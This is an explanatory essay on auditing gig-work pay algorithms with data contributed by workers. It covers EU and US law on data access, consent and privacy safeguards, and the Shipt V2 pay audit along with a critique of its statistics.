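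The Commission argues for the change partly on grounds of cost. It estimates that the whole package, which covers far more than access requests, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also considers it unfair that some people make a request hoping the company will refuse, so that they can demand money, while others offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A company can't easily prove what someone intended, so the Commission wanted a lower standard of proof for abuse.

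EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, replies that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful use of data. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that similar results would become harder to obtain, because workers might have to write narrower requests, contest refusals or pay for legal help. The study comes from the trade union side, and nobody knows how courts would interpret the new wording. But even if workers would eventually win, delay could hurt them. The Dutch appeal judgment came two years after the first rulings, and a pay formula may have changed again by then.

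The Omnibus would also change Article 22. When a company claims it had to automate a decision, the fact that a human could have made the decision equally well can currently count against the company. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that this would have strengthened Uber's position in the lock-out case.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have been more cautious about access requests than the Commission. Some wanted companies to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive. The Council's presidency warned in a June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that this would conflict with recent case law and cause more disputes over refusals. Later that month, the Council's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of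 the Council* (2026), focused on abusive intent, which the company would have to demonstrate. Workers suing a platform might still have their requests refused, since the draft's examples of abuse include a request meant to harm a court case.

The proposal is not yet law, so the existing rules still apply. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate a final text. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the groups in Parliament still disagreed widely in October. If contributors do want to check what a company holds about them and whether it uses the data lawfully, it would be sensible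 to say so in their requests now.

The Omnibus would not change British law. Britain amended its own rules in 2025 so that a company answering an access request only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search for the data.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from a platform without recruiting its users. This access is separate from the annual audits that Solarova and colleagues examined, in which the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ride-hailing apps were not on that list when the main part of the scheme opened in October 2025, so auditors of drivers' pay could not use Article 40 to get data from them.

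The scheme has two routes. Under the first, researchers can request data that the public cannot see, such as figures on what a recommendation system showed people. They apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if releasing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

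The second route covers data already public on the platform, such as posts and their share counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and non-profit groups outside universities can also qualify. Most of the early enforcement has concerned this route. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was failing to give researchers proper access, since X's terms banned even eligible researchers from scraping public data.

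If the first route works as intended, it could give auditors data on people who would never volunteer for a study, which data donation cannot do. But the auditor then has to trust the company to extract the data correctly. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had supplied to researchers left out about half of its American users. Auditors can use donated records to check the company's data. If 500 contributors' files show a type of post much more often than the platform's figures do for similar users, the auditor has reason to investigate both sources.

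### The Platform Work Directive

For gig workers, the more relevant law is the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, including decisions on pay. Platforms must explain the main factors a system uses and their relative importance. Self-employed platform workers have these rights too.

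The directive also strengthens data portability. Workers can obtain the data they generate through their work, including their ratings, and have the platform send it directly to someone else. An organisation such as Worker Info Exchange could then receive comparable files without reassembling dozens of tables for each driver. Workers' representatives can consult an expert about a platform's algorithms, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

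Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed the necessary legislation, so auditors need to check the law of the country where the contributors work. The Omnibus does not amend the directive. The Commission's proposed test of a requester's purpose would apply to requests under Article 15 of the GDPR, so portability could become an alternative if companies start refusing access requests.

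### The United States

No federal law in the United States gives people a general right to the data a company holds about them. California does give people this right, and since 2023 it has covered workers as well as consumers. Colorado has passed a transparency law for ride-hailing. Elsewhere, auditors usually need contributors to retrieve their own data. Drivers in the Colorado audit also did this, by linking their Uber accounts.

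Contributors can give auditors permission to use their data, but their consent does not bind the platform, whose terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated collection and shared passwords. A platform can close the accounts of people who break these terms or sue them for breach of contract. A driver whose account is closed loses the income from it, so auditors should explain this risk before anyone agrees to take part.

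Auditors have also worried about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and some prosecutors had treated breaches of a website's terms as a violation. In 2016 a group of academics challenged the law, including Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper on audit designs. Two others, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to test recruitment sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade.

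In March 2020, a federal court in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since the plaintiffs' planned research would therefore not violate the Act, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected the research. Other courts did not have to follow the ruling, but in 2021 the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who had searched a database for an improper reason. The Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, but it left open whether a written policy alone can limit what someone may access.

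These rulings greatly reduce the risk of prosecution, but platforms can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the Act. Later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. X made a similar claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed.

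### Facebook's disputes with NYU and AlgorithmWatch

Facebook blocked one of the best-known audits, Ad Observatory, by suspending the researchers' accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at New York University ran the project, in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut down the extension and delete the data, but they refused. Facebook suspended their accounts on 3 August 2021, which also cut off their access to its research tools, including its archive of political advertisements.

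Facebook said it was protecting privacy. It argued that the extension collected information about people who had never installed it or agreed to share anything, such as the names on accounts that had posted advertisements. Facebook also cited a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Under that order, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had paid $5 billion and promised to control outsiders' access to its users' data.

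The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, who had paid to show their names and messages to the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. On this evidence, Facebook was right that the data named people who had not consented, but had not shown that the extension exposed anything they meant to keep private.

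Two days after the suspension, the FTC rejected the legal part of Facebook's explanation. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine also complained that Facebook had invoked the order without contacting the agency first. Facebook then acknowledged that the order had not specifically required it to suspend the accounts, but the letter did not oblige it to restore them.

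AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, was in a similar dispute with Facebook, which owns Instagram. The group had recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which posts appeared in their Instagram feeds. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the company's ban on automated collection and violated the GDPR by gathering data about people whose posts appeared in volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could verify this in the published code.

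AlgorithmWatch understood Facebook to be threatening legal action if the two sides could not agree, but Facebook denied threatening to sue. The group ended the project in July 2021, saying it was too small to risk a lawsuit against such a large company. No court had considered whether Facebook was right.

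## Consent, privacy and control of contributed data

Facebook was right that contributed records can expose people, though it also had commercial reasons to resist outside audits. Some files in the British Uber study cover nearly a decade of a driver's work. A trip log shows where a driver usually starts and finishes, which is often near home, and gaps in the log show when the driver was ill or away. Some people who sent screenshots to the Shipt audit earned all their income from Shipt. Calacci and Pentland point out that whoever ran the tool could have estimated those workers' entire earnings if the tool had stored their phone numbers or other identifiers. Even a viewing history may reveal the viewer's politics or health to anyone who looks up the videos.

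### Agreeing to share an unseen file

Consent is informed if contributors understand what data they are giving, who will hold it and what it is for. Screenshots come closest to informed consent, because workers see every figure before they send it. Access requests are much further from it. Drivers in the British study authorised Worker Info Exchange before Uber had sent any data, and even the researchers needed time on site to work out what the files contained.

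Account linking can also collect more than a contributor expects. In the Colorado project, Calacci and colleagues retrieved each driver's ratings, vehicle details and payroll documents along with the trips. The system fetched new data every day, so a driver who agreed once kept contributing.

One solution is for auditors to ask for consent twice, first to obtain the file and then, after showing contributors what it contains, to keep the parts they agree to share. Local processing tools already work this way. Some people will drop out at the second request, so auditors who can't accept that loss should at least show contributors a sample file at the start.

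In *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 American policy experts and held design workshops with 14 gig workers. The experts had few privacy concerns because they expected to see only aggregate figures. The workers wanted to read the privacy terms before joining. Some feared that their data would leak or be sold, and two were especially nervous about location data reaching clients who had caused them trouble. One wanted to be able to revoke access later, and another objected to services that keep changing their terms and leave people to find the new opt-out.

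Most of the workers were still willing to share data if the system kept them anonymous. Hsieh and colleagues suspect this was partly because the workers had little experience of such projects and found the risks hard to imagine.

Payment can make consent less free if it persuades someone short of money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. A flat payment for the contributor's time is safer than one that rises with the amount of data. Contributors should also keep the payment if they delete entries or withdraw.

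Organisers can put pressure on people without offering money. The Colorado union recruited drivers through its email list, in WhatsApp groups and in person at the airport. Drivers trusted the union more than they would have trusted unknown academics, but it can be awkward to refuse a colleague, especially one whose help you may need if Uber closes your account. One organiser said some drivers stayed wary "no matter how many times we say to download this". Members evidently felt able to refuse, but organisers seem to have asked them more than once. It is better for organisers to introduce the project and for someone else to take consent, without telling the organisers who declined.

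### Passengers, friends and strangers

Contributed data can include information about people who did not agree to take part. A driver's records also describe passengers, some of whom the driver picked up at home. Social media exports can contain friends' messages, and a recording of a feed contains posts by people the contributor has never met.

Asking bystanders for consent can put contributors at risk. The Colorado researchers first planned to put a flyer with a QR code in each car, so that passengers could choose to scan it and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained or if Uber treated the flyer as forbidden advertising. The researchers switched to account linking, which was safer for drivers but supplied the passenger's price without the passenger's knowledge or consent.

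The case for collecting bystanders' data without consent is mainly practical. One evening's feed may contain posts by hundreds of people, and if each could veto the recording, nobody could audit feeds. The platform already holds the data, and the auditor seldom needs to know who the bystanders are. To calculate a take rate, for instance, auditors need the fare but not the passenger's name or address.

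The argument against collecting bystanders' data is that contributors can't consent for them. Bystanders don't know that a copy exists, so they can't ask anyone to delete it, and they suffer too if it leaks. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began this way. About 270,000 people used a personality quiz on Facebook, and through them the app collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The academic who wrote the quiz had told Facebook that the data was for research.

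The EU's GDPR allows researchers to process personal data on grounds other than consent, such as a task in the public interest. They need not notify every bystander whose data appears in a contribution if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must collect no more than they need and protect what they collect. An auditor who wants to keep passengers' addresses should therefore be able to say which calculation requires them.

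Audits often don't need exact locations or times. To identify airport trips, Calacci and colleagues only needed to know whether a ride started or ended in the airport's postcode. Auditors can likewise replace an exact address with a district and an exact time with the hour, but they should join the tables first. Uber's files had no trip number, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to trips by their timestamps, which would have been much harder with rounded times.

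Auditors who use data exports can extract the necessary fields on the contributor's device, so that friends' messages never leave it. Auditors who record feeds can avoid most of the privacy objection by collecting only advertisements, which advertisers paid to show to strangers. If they also need ordinary posts, they can store each account's category, such as "friend" or "news outlet", instead of its name.

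### Retaliation against contributors

Platforms can punish workers more easily than they can punish researchers, because a driver's income depends on an account that the company controls. Brahim Ben Ali, the French driver who says Uber refused or only partly met his data requests, also organised protests in 2019. He told Swissinfo that Uber then disconnected him without explanation. The reason could have been his data requests, the protests or something unrelated.

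A driver who gets no explanation can hardly prove retaliation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequate notice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

The collection method affects how easily a platform can identify contributors. An access request has to name the driver, so Uber knows who asked even if the auditors store the reply securely. Sending many requests together makes each driver less conspicuous. The Platform Work Directive also requires EU countries to protect workers who are penalized for using their rights under it.

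With account linking, the platform may never find out who took part. Argyle, the company that fetched the Colorado drivers' data, states in its terms that it has "no relationship" with platforms such as Uber, so it has no contractual duty to tell them. But Calacci and colleagues warn that a court order or subpoena could reveal the names. They stored names, contact details and account IDs in a separate table with restricted access, and drivers could ask for their data to be deleted at any time. Deletion was manual at first, but the system now deletes the data immediately.

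The union's organisers found it especially useful to tell legislators about individual rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more of the fare. Publishing such examples also creates a risk, because Uber could probably use the fare and date to find the ride in its own records and identify the driver. Auditors can ask the driver first, round the amounts and leave out the date. Contributors should also save copies of their earnings records before they join, because they could lose access to the app if they are deactivated and may need the records to challenge the decision.

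### The Oxford study's safeguards

The British Uber study split the work so that the university never received the drivers' names. Binns and colleagues, who are based at Oxford, describe these steps:

1. Each driver signed an affidavit authorising the access request, for worker advocacy and research.
2. The researchers obtained approval from the university's ethics committee and carried out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what could go wrong for the people in the data and how to prevent it. Worker Info Exchange updated its own assessment and its security controls.
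3. The two organisations signed a data transfer agreement before any records moved.
4. Worker Info Exchange processed the raw files on its dedicated laptop.
5. A second program removed direct identifiers and fields the study did not need. It also hashed each driver's Uber ID, replacing it with a code.
6. The university received the reduced records and analysed them on its own computers.

The researchers also discussed how Uber might retaliate and asked lawyers whether it could challenge the study, for example by claiming trade secrets. The lawyers thought the risk was low.

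The arrangement is a good model because a leak at the university would not directly expose anyone's name. Its main weakness is that Worker Info Exchange holds the complete files and has to keep them safe for as long as it needs them. Auditors who copy this design should agree on a date for deleting the raw files and keep the laptop offline whenever they can.

### Why hashed location histories are not anonymous

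A hash function turns an ID into a string of characters that looks random. The same ID always gives the same string, so researchers can follow one driver for years without knowing who it is. The ID is hard to calculate from the string, but anyone with a list of IDs can hash them all and look for a match. The driver or Worker Info Exchange could identify a record this way if necessary. Uber issued the IDs, so it could do the same unless the program mixed in a secret key before hashing.

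Even a perfect code leaves the trip data unchanged. The study covered 1.5 million trips over about nine years, or roughly 79,000 hours, an average of 19 trips an hour across all 258 drivers. If the data includes trip times, a passenger who knows that a driver took part and remembers the hour of one ride could narrow it to about 19 trips. Knowing the pickup district would probably leave one or two. A second ride with the same driver would almost certainly identify the driver's records, and the passenger could then read the driver's whole history. Uber could do this for every driver, because it has a record of every trip.

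Hashed records are pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Under the GDPR, they remain personal data for anyone who could realistically link them back to a person.

Auditors can make drivers harder to identify by giving each one a new code every month, but then they can no longer compare the same driver's pay before and after a new formula. For an audit of a pay change, it makes more sense to keep each driver's pay history intact and limit who can see it.

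Published averages also need privacy protection. The Shipt tool compared a worker's pay with that of others in the same metropolitan area only if at least ten other workers had registered there. Hsieh and colleagues note that people in places with few contributors are easier to identify. Binns and colleagues posted the code and data for their analysis publicly on GitHub. Drivers cannot withdraw their data from copies that others have already downloaded, so auditors should decide what to publish before they ask for consent.

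### Who decides on later uses

Contributors usually agree to one study, but their data may be useful for many others. The policy experts whom Hsieh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should control the data. Many favoured the workers, although two doubted that workers would have time to run a system for managing it. Most opposed involving platforms, and one expected data from a platform to give an inaccurately "rosy picture". The workers showed little interest in owning the system but cared about who could see the data. Most wanted policymakers to receive only group figures, though one Uber driver wanted them to see individual records of the fees Uber charges.

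| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University | An ethics board reviews new studies | Projects end, and workers elsewhere may not trust the university |
| Union or advocacy group | Workers often trust it already | It may prefer results that help its campaign |
| Cooperative | Contributors can own and govern it | It needs an income, perhaps from selling data |
| Data trust | Trustees must act in contributors' interests | Someone has to fund and supervise the trustees |

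In the Colorado project, the union received reports, but only the research team had the key to the full dataset. This limited the organisers' ability to select favourable records. Calacci and colleagues found that when the data did not support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that did. The drawback of full university control is that the drivers' own union must ask academics for help with each new question.

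Calacci and Pentland warn that if organisers take over a research tool, the ethics board's rules no longer apply. They suggest cooperatives and data trusts as possible replacements. In a data trust, trustees manage the data and have a legal duty to the people who contributed it. Calacci and Pentland describe trusts as proposals, but gig workers have tried a cooperative.

Driver's Seat, founded in the United States in 2019, was a driver-owned cooperative. Its free app recorded drivers' hours and earnings and, as The Rockefeller Foundation's *Using Data to Boost Incomes and Agency* explains, gave each driver a personal analysis. The cooperative made money by selling aggregate data and insights to municipalities, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). The DRK Foundation, which funded it, says governments could use the data for planning, policymaking and enforcement.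 Drivers might welcome enforcement against platforms but not against themselves, so members of such a cooperative need a say over who buys the data as well as a share of the proceeds.

It is unclear whether Driver's Seat still operates. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, describes its work in the past tense, lists ten members and cites funding as a challenge. A cooperative that may run out of money should state in its founding rules whether it will delete or transfer members' data if it closes.

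### Using research records in a funded lawsuit

The affidavits in the British study covered worker advocacy as well as research. In September 2026 a related foundation, WIE International, sued Uber in Amsterdam over its pay system. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that they work in seven European countries. Uber rejects the allegations. The investor Innsworth Capital is financing the case in return for a share of any compensation. This raises the question of whether records that drivers gave for research and advocacy may also be used to support a commercially funded lawsuit.

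Published findings raise fewer consent problems than drivers' files, because anyone may quote a published average without transferring a driver's data. Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems* cited the Oxford results when it announced the funding. Contributors should still know from the start that lawyers may use the results, since some might not want to help an investor profit.

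Using individual files, for example to calculate what each driver lost, is harder to justify. One driver might reasonably think that "worker advocacy" includes suing Uber for better pay, while another might have expected reports and campaigns. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one, and here a different organisation would be using it.

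WIE International's *Participation Agreement* requires drivers who join the claim to supply, on request, the information needed to decide whether they are owed compensation and how much. It also authorises the foundation to complain to regulators, go to court and claim damages under the GDPR, but its list of rights does not include the right of access. The agreement does not mention records that drivers gave earlier for research. Joining the lawsuit therefore does not clearly give permission to reuse those records.

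The agreement also gives drivers much less control than a typical research consent form. The foundation alone decides on strategy and may settle on drivers' behalf. It can transfer the agreement to someone else without the drivers' consent. It can also change the terms, although drivers may then leave without further obligations if the change materially disadvantages them. Drivers pay nothing if the case fails. If it succeeds, the investor may receive up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or up to 22.5% if the driver belongs to a union or similar organisation. The foundation will first try to make Uber pay this fee and the legal costs. If Uber does not pay, both come out of the driver's compensation.

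Drivers could leave freely until the foundation filed the case. A driver who leaves now still owes the fee and costs if they later receive compensation. Drivers in the Colorado study, by contrast, could withdraw and have their data deleted at any time.

There are good arguments for reuse. The drivers contributed because they wanted fairer treatment, the lawsuit might win them money, and many would probably not answer a second request. But a lawsuit exposes them to new risks. If the foundation relies on their files, Uber may ask the court for the underlying records to check the calculations, and drivers can't withdraw evidence that Uber has already seen. Auditors should therefore ask again before passing individual files to lawyers, and explain who is funding the case and what Uber might see. Drivers who refuse should be able to stay in the research.

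### What contributors receive in return

Organisers and researchers designed the Shipt tool to give workers something back immediately, which Calacci and Pentland call "compensation". After submitting at least ten orders, workers could text a command to see their average pay, how much of it came from tips, or what the old formula would have paid. They could also download their data. Nobody tested whether this persuaded people to contribute, and 47% of workers submitted all their orders in a single day. Drivers in the Colorado project saw the average, highest and lowest share of their fares that Uber had taken.

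Workers also want practical advice. In workshops run by Hsieh and colleagues, they asked how others set prices or dealt with difficult clients. But one delivery worker worried that sharing information about busy periods would draw colleagues to the same places and reduce everyone's earnings. Auditors can avoid this problem by giving each contributor their own pay figures and sharing only broad averages with the group.

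The larger benefits of contributing data are often collective. Colorado's transparency law, signed in June 2024, requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers believed the pooled data had helped them negotiate the law, though Calacci and colleagues could not trace any of its wording to their figures. The law covers every ride-hailing driver in the state, but only the 45 contributors took the risk of sharing their records.

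## Measuring Shipt's pay change against its old formula

A pay change is easiest to audit when the company published its previous formula, because auditors can then work out what each job would have paid before. Until 2020, Shipt, Target's grocery delivery service, had a published formula that paid workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so someone who delivered $50 of groceries earned $8.75 before tips. In January 2020 Shipt began testing a secret replacement formula, which workers called V2. Vice reported that Shipt planned to extend V2 to more than 230 new cities by the end of September.

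Shipt said V2 would pay for effort rather than for the price of the shopping. According to the Star Tribune's *Some Shipt workers plan to walk out because of changed payment model* (2020), V2 accounted for driving time, the number of items and busy delivery periods, but Shipt did not disclose the exact formula. Willy Solis, a worker from the Dallas area who helped organise protests, said the pay of people in the test markets had fallen by 25% to 50%. Shipt attributed some reports of low pay to a technical issue that it had since fixed. Workers could see their own pay drop but could not tell whether this was typical.

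### Turning screenshots into pay records

Workers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that helps people organise at work, first collected screenshots of pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. This was slow because many workers had completed hundreds of orders. Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, joined the project in the summer of 2020 and offered to automate the process with a website or a text-message service. Calacci and Pentland write that the organisers strongly preferred texting because many platform workers don't own a desktop computer.

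They called the tool the Shipt Calculator. According to the instructions in Coworker.org's *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0* (2020), workers gave the metropolitan area they worked in and sent up to three screenshots at a time. For each order, the tool recorded the value of the goods, the pay, the tip and the delivery date. Some workers sent orders from eight months earlier, but the average history went back about 45 days.

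By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland removed orders whose total pay did not equal the base pay plus the tip, since a mismatch suggested that the software had misread a figure. They also removed orders that paid more than $55 before tips or contained more than $500 of goods, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. The filters removed 61 workers but only 413 orders, so most of those workers had sent few orders.

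### Comparing each order with the old rule

The screenshots did not show which formula Shipt had used for an order. Calacci and Pentland inferred it by calculating the counterfactual pay, which is what the old rule would have paid for the same order:

counterfactual pay = $5 + 0.075 × value of the goods

If the actual payment matched this figure, they assigned the order to the old rule. They labelled every mismatch as V2 and subtracted the counterfactual pay from the actual pay to find what the worker had gained or lost. The table shows the formula applied to five sample orders from their paper.

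| Value of goods | Shipt paid | Old rule gives | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $170.03 | $17.75 | $17.75 | $0.00 | Old rule |
| $68.09 | $10.11 | $10.11 | $0.00 | Old rule |
| $115.39 | $13.65 | $13.65 | $0.00 | Old rule |
| $187.55 | $14.00 | $19.07 | −$5.07 | V2 |
| $317.30 | $25.52 | $28.80 | −$3.28 | V2 |

Under the old rule, the $170.03 order earns a 7.5% commission of $12.75 plus $5, which is exactly what Shipt paid. The $187.55 order would earn $14.07 plus $5, or $19.07, but Shipt paid $14.00, which is $5.07 less. Both V2 orders in this small sample paid less than they would have under the old rule, but V2 paid slightly more on average across the whole dataset.

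Calacci and Pentland classified 2,152 orders as paid under the old rule and 3,119 as paid under V2. Some workers had V2 orders as early as February. Others still received the old rate in mid-October, although Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) says Shipt finished the switch on 30 September. Calacci and Pentland found no consistent pattern in who moved to V2 first.

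This method is strong because it compares the pay for each V2 order with what the old rule would have paid for the same order. The worker, neighbourhood, season and basket are identical on both sides, so the auditors need no control group. They only have to know the old rule and read two numbers correctly. Comparing average pay would have been misleading. V2 orders paid $13.58 on average and old-rule orders $12.36, but part of that $1.22 difference could be because the V2 orders contained more expensive shopping.

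However, the method treats the set of completed orders as fixed. Workers could see a pay range before accepting an order, and they may have turned down orders for which V2 paid badly. The orders they accepted would then make V2 look more generous than it was across all the orders Shipt offered. V2 may also have changed how many orders workers completed in a week. The audit therefore measures the change in pay per completed order, which may differ from the change in a worker's income.

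### Higher average pay and widespread cuts

On average, V2 paid workers $0.57 more per order than the old formula would have. But about 41% of workers earned less per order under V2 (the paper gives both 41% and 42%), and half of those lost at least 10%. Almost a third earned more, and the rest presumably saw little or no change.

Shipt had said that average base pay remained "consistent overall" and was slightly higher in some markets. Workers said V2 had cut their pay, and both statements can be true. If five of twelve workers lose $1.40 per order, three see no change and four gain $3.50, the losses total $7 and the gains $14. Average pay then rises by about 58 cents per order, even though five of the twelve take a pay cut. In Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, Drew Ambrogi, who worked on the study at Coworker.org, rejected the company's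 emphasis on averages, saying that cutting the pay of 40% of people is "not a pay raise".

The measured losses were smaller than those workers had reported early on. In *Bargaining with the algorithm*, a first analysis from October 2020, Calacci found that workers who lost out earned 11% less per order on average, whereas Solis had described losses of 25% to 50%. But Solis was talking about total pay in the first test markets in the first half of the year. The later paper compares pay per order and uses only orders from late July onwards, because average pay in the earlier records was unstable. It therefore can't be used to check what workers in those markets said about the spring.

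The auditors could not tell why some workers lost money. They found no link with the state where a person worked, and pay was the only other information they had about the workers. The data also lacked the number of items and the driving time, so the auditors could not check whether V2 rewarded effort. The old rule paid the same for one $200 item as for 80 items at $2.50 each. If V2 worked as Shipt described, people who usually delivered a few expensive items would lose money and people with long shopping lists would gain, so the cuts are compatible with Shipt's explanation but don't confirm it.

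### Misread digits and a doubtful percentage

Labelling is the weakest step, because a misread digit also produces a mismatch with the old rule. The software sometimes dropped digits, reading a $16 payment as $6. If it recorded the $17.75 pay for the $170.03 order as $7.75, an order paid under the old rule would look like a V2 order with a $10 loss. The filter should catch this error, since the base pay and tip would no longer add up to the total.

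A misread value for the goods is harder to catch. If the software reads $170.03 as $70.03, the old rule gives $10.25, and the order appears to be a V2 order on which the worker gained $7.50. The filter compares only the pay figures, so it misses this error. Dropped digits in the value of the goods would exaggerate the gains from V2 and hide some of the cuts.

Some workers' records switched back and forth between the two formulas. These switches could be real, because workers sometimes cross into a test market for a day, as Solis did in March when he drove to the San Antonio area to try V2. But a misread screenshot would also look like a single V2 order in a long run of old-rule orders, so auditors should check those screenshots by eye. Calacci and Pentland tested the software on sample screenshots and investigated every error that workers reported, but they don't give an error rate.

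They also describe the average gain of $0.57 as an 8% increase, which doesn't fit their figures. V2 orders paid $13.58 on average, so the old rule would have paid roughly $13.01, and $0.57 is about 4% of that.

The most likely explanation is that they calculated a percentage for each worker and then averaged the percentages. If one worker's pay rises from $8 to $10 and another's falls from $16 to $15, their average gain is 50 cents on an average of $12, or about 4%. But the first worker gained 25% and the second lost about 6%, which averages to a gain of about 9%. Neither method is wrong, but the dollar figure is safer to quote because readers will probably take "8% more" to mean that Shipt's pay per order rose by 8%, which it did not.

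Calacci's first analysis, which covered 94 workers and 3,475 orders, found an average gain of $0.99 per order. It may have averaged over orders, whereas the later paper averaged over workers. In both analyses, 41% of workers were paid less than under the old formula. Coworker.org publicised the first result alongside a larger database of 6,503 records from 213 workers, so a reader could easily have missed that "40% of workers" meant about 39 people.

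### Whether the same workers kept losing

Calacci and Pentland report that workers who lost under V2 did so week after week from August to October. They take this as a sign that something about the algorithm "punished certain shoppers over others". The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because they sorted workers by their average result and then examined the same results by week. The losing group would tend to look worse in most weeks even if chance had put people in it.

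Quite a few of the workers who lost on average could plausibly have done so by chance. Suppose V2 treated everyone alike, with an average gain of $0.57 and a standard deviation of $3 across orders (the $3 is invented but reasonable). A worker with about 22 V2 orders, the average in the dataset, would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of losing on average. A better test would sort workers using half of their orders, then check whether those who lost also lost on the other half.

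Coworker.org also warned that the situation was worsening, since 60% of workers had earned less under V2 in the latest week. Each person completes few orders in a single week, so this share can vary widely from week to week. The later paper describes a steady gap rather than a growing one.

The main finding holds even if chance played a role. If Shipt paid someone less for the recorded orders than the old rule would have, that person lost money on those orders. But chance could undermine the further claim that V2 systematically disadvantages particular people and will keep doing so.

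### Hourly pay and the minimum wage

The organisers also wanted to know what workers earned per hour. The screenshots gave delivery times but not starting times, so Calacci and Pentland counted a shift as the time between a worker's first and last deliveries of the day. The average shift lasted 8.2 hours. Before tips, 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage, and 29% of workers had at least one such shift. In Ohio, where the minimum wage was $8.70, median pay under V2 was $7.57 an hour.

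This definition leaves out the time a worker spends shopping and driving before the first delivery, although it counts the pay for that order. If someone starts at nine and completes five one-hour orders in a row, the first delivery is at ten and the last is at two. The shift appears to last four hours instead of five, so the estimated hourly pay is 25% too high. The error is smaller on longer days.

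Breaks have the opposite effect. Someone who makes one delivery at ten in the morning and another at six in the evening appears to have worked eight hours for two orders, even if they spent the afternoon at home or working for another app. Calacci and Pentland therefore call their estimate an upper bound on working hours, which isn't quite right because it omits work done before the first delivery. The true share of shifts below the minimum wage could be higher or lower than 35%, and Calacci and Pentland accept that the hourly figures are rough.

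Tips averaged more than $10 per order, which would lift many shifts above the minimum wage, but 26% of orders had no tip. The estimates also ignore what workers paid for their own cars and fuel. Shipt treated its workers as independent contractors, who, as Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out, have no legal right to the minimum wage. The comparison is therefore a benchmark for low pay and doesn't show that Shipt broke wage law.

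### Shipt's response and what changed

Shipt defended V2 as a better measure of effort. Its chief communications officer, Molly Snyder, told Gizmodo that workers saw a guaranteed minimum payment, the delivery address and the list of items before deciding whether to accept an order.

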